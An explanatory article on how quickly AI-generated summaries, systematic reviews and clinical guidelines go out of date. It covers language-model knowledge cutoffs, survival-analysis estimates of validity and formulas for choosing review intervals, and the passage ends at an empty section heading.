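# How fast AI-generated knowledge goes out of date and how often to review it

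## What it means for an AI-written summary to go out of date

A text goes out of date when the facts or evidence behind it change but the wording does not. Publishers of encyclopaedias, medical guidelines and safety manuals have long handled this by issuing new editions. AI-written text ages in the same way, but the information the system draws on is already somewhat old when it starts writing. Most of this text comes from large language models, programs that learn patterns from a large body of writing and generate text by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. People use them to summarise research and draft guidance, and someone who reads the result a year later may see no sign that anything has changed.

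Suppose that in June 2026 a language model wrote a summary of open problems in mathematics, which said that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with a $1 million prize for a proof. The summary was still correct in August, when Anthropic reported that its language model Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis but had found a related result. That month Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next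 day. The June summary is now out of date because the problem's status has changed and the text has not.

### Wrong, out of date, or merely old

An editor who doubts an old summary needs to know whether it was wrong when written or has since gone out of date, because the remedies differ. If the June summary had described the Riemann hypothesis as disproved, it would have been wrong when written. Checking it against its sources that day would have caught the error, while a review planned for a year later would have left the error in place until then.

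A statement is out of date, or stale, if it was correct when written but is no longer correct, or is no longer the best-supported answer. The second case matters mostly outside mathematics. A drug recommendation, for example, rarely becomes false overnight, but a larger trial may make another drug the better choice. A newer statement supersedes an older one if it also takes over the older one's authority, as when a medical society reissues a guideline. Nothing has superseded the June summary in that sense, so it can stay on a web page looking as reliable as it did in June.

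A text can also be correct even though its sources are old. The June summary may well take the year 1859 from a 1970s textbook, and the year is still right. Old sources are a reason to check a text again, but in medicine the check usually confirms it. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier studies of systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation. Systematic reviews search for all the research on a question by a stated method and combine the findings. In those studies, only 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews ended up with changed results and conclusions. The studies could count only the reviews that had been updated, which were between 37% and 70% of the library, so the share may be different among those that had not.

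### What a language model holds in memory

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Model memory is whatever the model can answer from its parameters alone, without looking anything up, so it has the same cutoff. Developers could in principle keep updating it, but according to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), they seldom do because further training of a large model is often impractical and can damage the knowledge and abilities it already has, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's memory therefore usually stays the same until the next release.

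In an example from the same paper, researchers asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model based its answer on older, less protective US thresholds. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, but the researchers estimated that the model's knowledge ended around October 2023. The answer included no warning that it might be out of date.

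A single cutoff date simplifies how a model's knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. Its average, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop well but doesn't reflect the first. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell for events after September 2023, but the company had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. An assistant's own account of its cutoff is therefore poor evidence of the real date.

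Some developers now publish a more careful cutoff date. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff and defines it as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates are June 2026. In October, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave the same month for its three other current models, so the knowledge of all four ends before the Riemann proof.

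A model writing from memory can produce a sentence today that stopped being true last year, which blurs the line between wrong and out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using dated records of who held which post. It counts a fact as drifted if the recorded answer now differs from the recorded answer at the model's cutoff. In the paper's example, a team had coach A until 2020, coach B until 2023 and coach C since then, and in 2026 someone asks a model with a 2022 cutoff who the coach is. If the model names B, its answer was true when its training data ended. If it names A, its answer was already out of date by then. If it names D, who never coached the team, it has probably made the name up, although the paper warns that a gap in the records can make a real coach look like an invention.

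All three answers are wrong on the day the model gives them, but A and B are wrong because the model's memory was already out of date. Likewise, if a model writes a summary from memory in December 2026 and still lists the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem, the summary is wrong from the start because the model's memory is out of date. Readers can't detect this from the tone, since models give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones.

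Retrieval gets round the cutoff without changing the model's parameters. When a question comes in, a program fetches documents from the web or a private collection, and the model answers from them. With a search tool, a model whose training stopped in June 2026 can report the Riemann proof correctly in December. Developers sometimes supply the text themselves. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced part of the standing instructions that Anthropic gives to Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about an episode involving US export controls that took place after the model's training ended. According to the instructions, Claude has this information "only from this notice", things may have developed since, and the model should look for newer information when it can search.

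That caution applies to anything a model retrieves, because retrieved documents can also be out of date. A search in December that found only the Scientific American article from August would put the outdated line back into the answer.

### Five dates behind one text

Several dates affect how current the June summary is. For example, its main source could be a survey article from 2024, and the model's training data could end in January 2026. The last search for sources could run on 1 June 2026, the model could generate the text on 10 June, and someone could read it on 5 December. The page will probably be dated 10 June, which is less useful to the reader than the date of the last search.

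A summary's age counts from its search date, the last day anyone looked for its sources, because it cannot include research that appeared later. In *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, Beller, Chen and colleagues (2013) took a random sample of 300 medical reviews and found a median of 8.0 months between the last search and publication. About a tenth took more than 18 months. Only 47% gave the search date in the abstract, which is all that many readers read.

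A language model can produce a summary within minutes of searching, while a review may spend months with a journal. This advantage disappears when the model writes from memory, because the training cutoff then takes the place of the search date. On the dates above, the June summary would have been about five months old on the day it appeared. In many texts, the model looks up part of the subject and fills in the rest from memory, so neighbouring sentences have different ages and readers can't tell from the page which are older.

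A summary is also limited by the dates of its sources. If a search on 1 June finds nothing newer than the 2024 survey, the summary describes the field as it was in 2024, which is out of date unless nothing has changed since. Whether this does harm depends on when someone reads the summary. The line about the Riemann hypothesis was true for someone reading it in June but misleads someone reading it in December.

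### Measuring how long summaries last

The Riemann line lasted five months, but one case can't show how quickly summaries in general go out of date. To estimate a rate from many cases, researchers use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain these methods for cancer research in *Survival Analysis Part I*, where the event may be a death or a relapse. They stress that researchers must state what the event is and when timing starts. For a summary, timing can start at the search date, and the event can be the first day on which a main conclusion is no longer correct or no longer the best-supported answer. The Riemann case also needs a rule for choosing the end date, since the proof came out on 20 November and the certificate a day later.

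In a hypothetical study, an editor follows ten summaries for five years. Five go out of date, at 6, 12, 24, 30 and 48 months. The publisher takes one offline at 18 months to save money, while it is still correct. The other four are still correct when the study ends at 60 months. Statisticians call these last five summaries censored, because each was still correct when observation stopped and nobody saw how much longer it would last.

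The usual method for estimating the share of cases that survive over time comes from a 1958 article by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) works through it with ten hospital patients. At each event, the method divides the number of cases that survived it by the number under observation just before, then multiplies the result by the share that had survived until then.

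| Age in months | Under observation just before | What happens | Share still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | one goes out of date | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 12 | 9 | one goes out of date | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 18 | 8 | publisher withdraws one | 0.80 |
| 24 | 7 | one goes out of date | 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69 |
| 30 | 6 | one goes out of date | 0.69 × 5/6 = 0.57 |
| 48 | 5 | one goes out of date | 0.57 × 4/5 = 0.46 |
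| 60 | 4 | study ends | 0.46 |

The survival curve plots the last column against age. It falls in steps, and the median survival time is the age at which it first reaches one half or less, here 48 months. An editor who left out the censored cases and averaged the five known lifetimes would get 24 months, because that average excludes the summaries that lasted longest.

The rate of change, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance per year that a still-valid summary goes out of date. The estimate is the number of summaries that went out of date divided by the total time the editor watched each summary while it was valid, added up over all of them. For these ten summaries, that time is 378 months, or 31.5 years. Five went out of date, which gives a rate of 0.16 per year, or a chance of about 15% in any one year. If the rate were constant, the share still valid after t years would be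 e^(−0.16t), and half the summaries would be out of date after 0.693/0.16, or about 4.4 years, which is close to the four years on the curve.

Writers often call such a figure a half-life, as Beller and colleagues do when they quote 5.5 years for the conclusions of medical reviews. The term comes from radioactive decay and implies a constant rate, meaning that each further half-life removes half of what is left and a summary that has already lasted four years faces the same risk next year as a new one. The observed rate for the ten summaries was not constant. They went out of date at 0.20 per year up to month 30 and at 0.09 after that, although a single late event is too little to show a real slowdown. Clark and colleagues show hazards that rise, fall, or rise and then fall over time. A median is still meaningful in all these cases, but it can't be extrapolated to later years.

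The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of a changing rate. It stayed open for 167 years, and a rate estimated from that record would have made the June summary look safe for decades. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that the method assumes cases entering a study early and late have the same chances of survival, but a summary of open problems from 1990 clearly did not have the same chance of staying current as one from 2026.

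In a survival curve of summaries, censoring must be unrelated to the outcome. If a publisher quietly deletes summaries that look doubtful, the rest will appear to last longer than they do. The curve's meaning also depends on whether it tracks whole summaries or single claims, because a long text can go out of date in many places. If each of fifty claims has a 1% chance of going out of date within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

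### Four views on keeping knowledge current

One approach is to re-examine every document at a fixed interval, as under Cochrane's two-year updating policy, which *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* questions. A second is to wait for a signal such as a large new trial, a retraction or a safety alert. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* reports on a scheme that ranked medical reviews by how urgently they needed an update. A third is to keep searching and add new studies as they appear, which produces a living review, and *Systematic online living evidence summaries* proposes tools to make this practical. A fourth is to have the assistant look up the answer each time someone asks and rely on model memory as little as possible.

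## How long systematic reviews and guidelines stay valid

All four approaches need an estimate of how fast documents go out of date, and the best estimates come from medicine. Researchers have searched for evidence that appeared after reviews and guidelines were published, and worked out when each document first needed changing. Their estimates of the share going out of date range from about 3% a year to more than 40%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between fields, but much of it comes from what each team chose to count.

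### One hundred reviews

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), by a team at the University of Ottawa, is often used as a benchmark in later studies. The team studied 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and indexed in ACP Journal Club, a digest of selected research for practising doctors. Each review evaluated a particular drug, device or procedure and included only trials that assigned patients to treatments at random or nearly so. The median review covered 13 trials and 2,663 participants.

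A review's survival time ended at the first signal that it needed updating. *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) sets out numerical and descriptive tests for these signals. For the numerical tests, the team pooled the new trials with the review's original result for its main outcomes and for any outcome involving deaths. A signal occurred if the result gained or lost statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. The team ignored changes where both p-values were between 0.04 and 0.06, such as a move from 0.041 to 0.059.

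A change of at least half in the size of the effect was also a signal that a review needed updating. For example, if a review found that a treatment cut the risk of death by 30% and new trials brought the figure down to 10%, the benefit would be a third of what it was, and the review would need updating even if both results were statistically significant.

The descriptive tests compared the review's wording with that of a newer pooled analysis, guideline, textbook or pivotal trial. A trial counted as pivotal if it had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier trial or appeared in one of five leading general medical journals. The team rated each conclusion on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" through "uncertain" to "definitely ineffective". A change was potentially invalidating, meaning that doctors should stop acting on the review, if the rating moved two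 or more places or if there was new evidence that harms outweighed benefits or that another treatment was clearly better. A move of one place or a new caveat about which patients benefit was a major change.

By these tests, 57 of the 100 reviews had a signal. The median survival time was 5.5 years from publication (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). The signal came within two years for 23 reviews, within one year for 15, and by the day of publication for seven.

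Reviews on cardiovascular topics reached a signal for updating at 2.70 times the rate of the others, and reviews whose trials had disagreed with one another at 2.15 times. In a longer analysis of the same 100 reviews, those with more than 13 trials reached a signal at about 0.55 times the rate of the rest. A new trial larger than any in the review slightly shortened the time to a signal. However, no feature of the original reviews significantly predicted a signal within two years. With only 23 such early signals, the team could have missed a moderate effect, but editors can't use these results to identify at publication which reviews will need attention first. The team also judged the signals without specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some of them or noticed others.

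### One recommendation at a time

Researchers in Spain followed individual recommendations instead of whole documents. They chose four guidelines from the Spanish National Health System's programme, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity, all published in 2008 or 2009. They then drew a random sample of 113 of the guidelines' 249 recommendations.

The researchers listed the clinical questions and recommendations, then asked 24 clinical experts which ones had gone out of date, and 17 replied. Information specialists reran the guidelines' literature searches to cover the years since the original searches and found 39,136 references. The researchers added the experts' suggestions, removed duplicates and kept the 951 relevant references. They matched each reference to the recommendations it affected and sorted the recommendations by their number of new references.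 Two clinicians and a specialist in guideline methods then assessed the 668 references linked to the sample and marked as "key" any that could trigger an update. A recommendation with at least one key reference counted as needing an update.

They found 69 key references affecting 25 recommendations. Measuring each recommendation's validity from the original search to the publication of its first key reference, they found that 92.0% were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. The work took 43 people a total of 1,171 hours, nearly half of it on the first screening and matching. That is about 47 hours for every out-of-date recommendation they found.

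The judges often disagreed about which references were key. Agreement between the clinicians and the methods specialist was 0.1 to 0.2 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another panel might have produced a noticeably different curve from the same references.

### Where the three-year rule comes from

Many guideline programmes recommend a new review every three to five years. That advice goes back to a study of 17 guidelines from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues, 2001). The researchers surveyed the panels that had written the guidelines and searched for evidence up to March 2000. They found that seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one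 and three were still valid, and they could reach no conclusion on the other one.

*Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002) classed seven guidelines as obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on heart failure, unstable angina, depression and cataract. It recommended keeping three unchanged, two on pressure ulcers and one on cardiac rehabilitation. For the other six, such as those on low back pain and cancer pain, it recommended keeping the text and appending the new evidence.

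Using survival analysis, Shekelle and colleagues estimated that 90% of the guidelines were still valid at 3.6 years (confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6) and that half were out of date at 5.8 years. They concluded that, as a general rule, guideline bodies should reassess their guidelines every three years, a little before 10% would be out of date. In a companion paper, *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) warned that any scheduled review can come too early in a slow-moving field and too late in a fast-moving one.

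Researchers later found a similar lifespan for the guidelines that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes for the health service in England and Wales. In *Median life span of a cohort of National Institute for Health and Care Excellence…* (2014), about 86% of the guidelines were still up to date after three years, and the median lifespan was 60 months.

### Turning the curves into yearly rates

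These figures use different starting points and periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly rates of change. On a survival curve, the yearly rate over a period is ln(share valid at the start / share valid at the end), divided by the period's length in years. Of the Ottawa reviews, 93 were still valid at publication and 85 a year later, so the first-year rate is ln(93/85), or about 0.09. This leaves out the seven reviews that already had a signal when they appeared, because their evidence changed before publication. Counting them would raise the first-year rate to 0.16.

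| Documents | Period | Share still valid | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews, from publication | year 1 | 93% to 85% | 0.09 |
| | year 2 | 85% to 77% | 0.10 |
| | years 2 to 5.5 | 77% to 50% | 0.12 |
| 113 Spanish recommendations, from search | year 1 | 100% to 92.0% | 0.08 |
| | year 2 | 92.0% to 85.7% | 0.07 |
| | year 3 | 85.7% to 81.3% | 0.05 |
| | year 4 | 81.3% to 77.8% | 0.04 |
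| 17 US guidelines | first 3.6 years | 100% to 90% | 0.03 |
| | years 3.6 to 5.8 | 90% to 50% | 0.27 |
| NICE guidelines, from publication | first 3 years | 100% to 86% | 0.05 |
| | years 3 to 5 | 86% to 50% | 0.27 |

The rate for reviews stays close to one in ten a year, and the rise from 0.09 to 0.12 is small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the 15 reviews with a signal in the first year have a confidence interval of 9 to 24. The rate for recommendations halves over four years, as one would expect from a mixture of fast-moving and settled topics, because the fast-moving ones drop out first. The decline could also be due to chance, since the percentages correspond to only about nine, seven, five and four recommendations in successive years.

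The rate at which whole guidelines go out of date rises steeply after three or four years, probably in part because panels tolerate a few outdated lines and judge the whole guideline outdated only once enough of them have built up. The review schedule may also contribute, since NICE assessed its guidelines three years after publication and some earlier changes may have been found only then.

As with the text of fifty claims, the result depends on whether we count individual statements or whole documents. The four Spanish guidelines contained an average of about 62 recommendations each. If each recommendation has a 92% chance of staying valid for a year, and we again assume independence, the chance that all 62 do is 0.92^62, or about 0.6%. Yet 90% of the US guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years. These results are compatible because the first counts any recommendation that needs attention,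 while the second counts only guidelines that need an update as a whole. The 0.6% is also too low, because a single large trial can affect several recommendations in one guideline and none in others. Even so, an editor who wants every line of a long guideline to be current should expect to change something every year.

These rates are also old. The reviews date from 1995 to 2005, the evidence on the US guidelines stops in 2000, and the Spanish guidelines appeared in 2008 and 2009. Researchers now publish many more studies each year, which gives a signal more chances to appear. But the body of existing evidence is also larger, and in the Ottawa analysis reviews with more trials lasted longer. It is hard to tell whether repeating the studies today would produce higher or lower rates.

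### Time lost before publication

The seven reviews that already had a signal when they were published went out of date while their authors were writing, revising and waiting for a journal to publish them. Across the Ottawa reviews, the median time from the last search to indexing in a database was 1.4 years. The median time from search to publication was 0.6 years for Cochrane reviews and 1.3 years for reviews in journals.

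Counting from the search date instead of publication lowers the early part of the curve. Only 4% of the Ottawa reviews had a signal within a year of their search and 11% within two years, compared with 15% and 23% counted from publication. The yearly rates are about 0.04 in the first year after the search and 0.08 in the second. A straight line between the 4% and 11% figures gives about 7% at 1.4 years, which matches the share that had a signal at publication.

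Beller and colleagues measured a delay of 8.0 months between last search and publication for reviews from 2009 to 2011, down from the 61 weeks found in an earlier study. More than half of the 8.0 months came before the journal accepted the paper, with a median of 5.1 months from search to acceptance, so faster printing alone would not have solved the problem.

Reviews of social policy take much longer. The Campbell Collaboration publishes systematic reviews on subjects such as crime, education and welfare. Pan, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, examined 186 of them and found a median of 1.67 years between database search and publication. They also state that more than half appeared over two years after the search, which is impossible with that median. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports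 a median of 20 months, which supports the lower figure. If the Ottawa rates applied to social policy, about 9% of reviews would have a signal after 20 months.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe existing data on publication lag as largely outdated and plan to measure the lag for reviews published in leading medical journals from 2023 to 2025 (*Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals*). According to the surveys they cite, nearly 20% of reviews rely on a search more than a year old. Cochrane requires a search within the 12 months before publication and prefers one within six.

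### Faster and slower evidence

The highest rate comes from NICE's living guidelines on COVID-19. Staff searched for new evidence every week and updated individual recommendations as needed. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, followed 1,182 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022, counting each updated version as a new one. NICE updated or withdrew 954 of them, a rate of about 0.56 per recommendation per year, which means a recommendation had a 43% chance of being updated or withdrawn within a year.

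New evidence accounts for only part of that rate. The count includes 163 minor updates, such as changed links or clearer wording, and it treats a withdrawn recommendation as a major change. The median lifespan was 739 days, but only a quarter of recommendations were still in force six weeks later. That looks more like NICE withdrawing recommendations in batches than responding to trials one by one. The drug recommendations probably give a better idea of how fast the evidence changed. Their median lifespan was 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments.

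COVID-19 was a new disease with no earlier research on it, so McFarlane and colleagues caution against applying their survival times elsewhere. Their results also seem to conflict with evidence from cardiology on which recommendations last longest. In the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations drawn from quantitative evidence had a median lifespan of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those drawn from the committee's consensus. The American College of Cardiology's *Durability of Class I ACC AHA Clinical Practice Guideline* (2014) covers the strongest class of recommendation in US heart guidelines. Guideline panels retained 90.5% of those that rested on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those that rested on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those that rested on opinion.

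Most of the consensus recommendations concerned how to organise services, which explains some of the difference, but the pattern also holds among treatment recommendations alone, at 205 days for those based on quantitative evidence and 354 days for those based on consensus. A more likely explanation is that the two fields were at different stages. In cardiology, several large trials may already have settled a question, so another trial seldom changes the answer. The first trials of a COVID-19 drug were mainly a sign that active research would produce more results. The Spanish results fit this explanation, since 18 of the 25 recommendations that needed an update came from the group with more new references. In those results, the strength of a recommendation made no detectable difference.

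### Signals and changed conclusions

A signal is a reason to recheck a document, but its advice may still be right. Some of the Ottawa criteria cover evidence that supports the review, such as a trial that proves a "promising" treatment works or shows that it also helps children. In the Spanish sample, most of the key references changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. Only nine changed the direction of the advice, all for the same recommendation on drug treatment for depression. After about four years, 25 of 113 recommendations needed an update, but new evidence had reversed only one.

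*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) counted changed conclusions directly by comparing the 1998 and 2002 versions of 362 Cochrane reviews. Of the 254 that had been updated, 23 (9%) had a new conclusion. Over four years, that is about 0.02 a year, a fifth of the rate for signals in the Ottawa reviews. At the Ottawa rates, about 40% of reviews would have had a signal within four years of publication.

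Some of this gap may come from differences between the two sets of reviews rather than from how each team defined a change. A third of the 1998 Cochrane reviews came from a single group, on pregnancy and childbirth, and the median review had only five studies. French and colleagues also accepted each review's conclusions as its authors stated them, so their count would miss cases where an author misread new evidence.

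The same data can be used to check one of the Ottawa team's numerical tests, whether the main result gained or lost significance. This happened in 11 of the 119 reviews that had gained new studies and had comparable results. Four of those 11 had a new conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 108. Reviews with a change in significance were therefore about four times as likely to have a new conclusion, but most of them kept their old one. Most of the new conclusions were in reviews without such a change, usually because a different outcome had changed.

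In *Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*, researchers examined 24 US reviews 11 to 62 months after their last search. They rated two as a high priority for updating, five as medium and 17 as low.

Conclusions can also hold when a review is missing much of the evidence. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) examined 60 Cochrane reviews from 2010 that had gained new trials, and calculated the share of all relevant trial participants that each review covered. The median share was 90% a year after publication and 74% at the search for the next update. The 60 reviews were among 204 that had been updated, of which only eight had a new conclusion.

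The eight reviews whose conclusions changed also went longer before being updated, a median of 48 months compared with 33 months for reviews whose conclusions stayed the same. Eight is a small sample, but the difference suggests that review authors were not prioritizing the reviews that most needed updating.

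## The case for reviewing on fixed dates

Giving every document a date for its next check is one way to keep the most outdated reviews from waiting longest. The publisher sets an interval, say three years, and someone checks the document when the interval ends, even if nobody suspects a problem. With a yearly interval, the June summary of open problems in mathematics would be due for review on 1 June 2027, a year after its search date.

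A publisher can run this system from a calendar, without staff to follow new research between review dates or a forecast of which documents will go out of date first. Such forecasts are hard to make. In the Ottawa study, reviews on cardiovascular topics tended to reach a signal sooner than others, but no feature of a review significantly predicted a signal within two years.

Fixed dates are also easy to audit. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and update it as needed (DLA Piper, 2025). A regulator can check the annual requirement from the dates of the reviews. Developers who make a "material modification" must also publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not define the term, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether this deadline applies.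 A fixed date does not ensure a careful review, though, because a developer could meet it with a quick reading that changes nothing.

Scheduled reviews can also find changes that nobody noticed. Search engines keep copies of web pages and refresh them with crawlers, programs that revisit the pages. Some websites publish a sitemap, a file that can list when each page last changed. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Google researchers Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) compared sitemap signals with the changes on the pages. Fewer than half of the changes came with a signal, so a crawler that waited for signals would have missed most of them. Under the rule the researchers derived, a crawler revisits a page once the time since its last visit, plus a certain amount for each signal, passes a threshold, so a page can come due without any signal.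 Medical publishers probably miss less, since a large new trial is harder to overlook than an edited web page.

### Who uses fixed dates

Most organisations that write medical guidelines review them at fixed intervals. In the international survey *The updating of clinical practice guidelines*, 22 of 36 organisations checked their guidelines every three to five years, 11 did so more often, and the other three varied the interval. Of 35 handbooks on how to write guidelines, 25 state how long to wait between updates, most often two to three years, but only eight explain how to judge whether a guideline needs updating.

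NICE used to review its guidelines in full every three years. Its *Interim clinical guideline surveillance process and methods guide 2013* (2013) replaced this with a review every two years, alternating between rapid and full reviews, partly because the literature searches took so much work. NICE put guidelines in slow-moving fields on a "static list" and reviewed them only every five years unless important evidence appeared sooner.

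NICE (2025) now sets no standard interval for reviewing its guidelines. When staff publish a guideline, they decide what monitoring it needs, and they can decide separately for groups of recommendations within it. They may plan a review for when new research results are likely to arrive, if the evidence left real uncertainty and research that could settle the question is planned or under way.

Cochrane's former policy was that authors should assess each review every two years and update it if necessary, or else add a note explaining why they did so less often. With 5,418 reviews in the library in February 2013, that meant about 2,700 assessments a year, but authors updated only about 20% of reviews every two years. Some groups kept to a schedule with less work. Under Cochrane's *Updating policy up to 31 March 2023*, the cystic fibrosis group reran the searches for certain reviews at regular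 intervals. It updated the text in full if it found new evidence, and otherwise changed only the search date.

Cochrane no longer sets an interval. In *Updating a review*, part of the current handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) advise authors to assess reviews "periodically" and to base the decision to update on whether the question still matters and whether new data or methods would meaningfully affect the findings. Since April 2025, authors who propose an update have had to answer a set of questions on these points, and Cochrane uses the answers to decide whether to approve it.

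In March 2026 Cochrane changed its rules on who may update a review. Previously, an update needed at least one author from the previous version, and an entirely new team had to start again with a new protocol, the detailed plan for a review. *Author Digest, March 2026* (Cochrane, 2026) announced that a new team can now update a review without a new protocol if the scope and methods do not change significantly, the previous authors agree, and all the original and new authors sign a form. Cochrane said it wanted to reduce "unnecessary process barriers", and its publisher, Wiley, had confirmed that new authors may reuse material from the old version with proper credit. The change does not affect how often reviews are due, but it addresses a weakness of any schedule, since a due date achieves nothing if the original authors have moved on and nobody else is allowed to do the work.

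### How much of the time a document is out of date

Suppose that a document goes out of date at a constant rate r per year, and that a reviewer checks it every T years and corrects whatever has changed. The chance that it is still valid t years after a review is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval from 0 to T gives the share of time for which the document is valid:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

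The share of time it spends out of date is therefore 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same expression for stored copies of web pages and called the share of time a copy is up to date its "freshness".

When rT is small, the share of time out of date is close to rT/2, because the document goes out of date about r times a year and each change waits on average half the review interval, T/2, for the next review. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same average delay for machines whose faults show up only at inspection. With a yearly review, the line about the Riemann hypothesis would have waited from 20 November to 1 June, slightly longer than average.

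The median of 5.5 years for the Ottawa reviews corresponds to a rate of 0.693/5.5, or 0.126 a year. At that rate, a document reviewed every two years is out of date about 12% of the time, and one reviewed every five years is out of date about 26% of the time. The table also includes two rates from other studies, 0.02 for Cochrane reviews changing their conclusions and 0.56 for NICE updating or withdrawing its COVID-19 recommendations.

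| Rate per year | Review every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.126 | 6% | 12% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.56 | 23% | 40% | 52% | 66% |

The last row overstates how often the advice would have misled anyone, because the rate of 0.56 includes minor edits and withdrawals.

The rate at which whole guidelines go out of date climbs steeply after three or four years. At the early rates of 0.03 to 0.05 a year, a guideline reviewed every three years is out of date only 4% to 7% of the time, and the review comes just before the rate climbs. That is a good reason for the three-year rule, as long as the panel judges the guideline as a whole and can tolerate a few outdated lines.

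Even spacing matters too. Coffman, Lui and Weber (1998), in *Optimal robot scheduling for web search engines*, showed that a crawler minimizes the time its copy of a page is out of date by spacing its visits as evenly as possible. Under Cho and Garcia-Molina's formulas, if a page changes on average once between visits, the stored copy is current 63% of the time with evenly spaced visits and 50% with visits at random moments. An editor who reviews documents whenever there is time gives up a similar benefit.

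### Choosing the interval

Shorter intervals mean more reviews to pay for. If each review costs c and each year out of date costs L, the yearly cost of a document is about

c/T + L × rT/2

As the interval T grows, the cost of reviewing falls and the loss from outdated text rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2c/(rL)). *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* sets up the same problem for machines and adds the cost of replacing a failed unit. For a document, the equivalent would be the cost of rewriting the outdated part. This cost has little effect on the best interval, because the editor makes about r rewrites a year on any reasonably frequent schedule.

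Suppose leaving a document out of date for a year costs 100 times as much as reviewing it. At a rate of 0.126 per year, the best review interval is √(2/(0.126 × 100)), or 0.40 years, which is about five months. The document is then out of date about 2.5% of the time. If software made each review 100 times cheaper, the best interval would shrink only tenfold, to about two weeks, because it depends on the square root of the review's cost. The time out of date would also fall tenfold, to about 0.25%. Cheap reviews therefore justify frequent checks but not constant ones, even if reviews introduce no errors.

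By the same reasoning, a publisher's existing interval implies how much a year out of date costs relative to a review. At the Ottawa rate, and using the exact formula because rT is no longer small, a three-year interval is best if a year out of date costs about 2.3 times as much as a review. A five-year interval is best if the two cost about the same. The Spanish researchers spent 1,171 hours checking four guidelines, or about 290 hours each. On those figures, a programme with a five-year rule is treating a year of outdated advice as no worse than 290 hours of staff time, which seems low for a national guideline on stroke or depression. The programme may have no money for more reviews. It may also expect most changes to be minor, and new evidence reversed only one of the 113 Spanish recommendations.

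An editor does not need a precise rate to choose a reasonable interval. If the rate is wrong by a factor of four, the interval will be wrong by a factor of two. One of the two equal costs then doubles and the other halves, so the total rises by only about a quarter. Engineers also use rough rules for this kind of problem. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* offers a simple approximation for how often to inspect a machine, since finding the exact best interval takes a numerical search and knowledge of how failure times are distributed.

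### Sharing out a limited number of reviews

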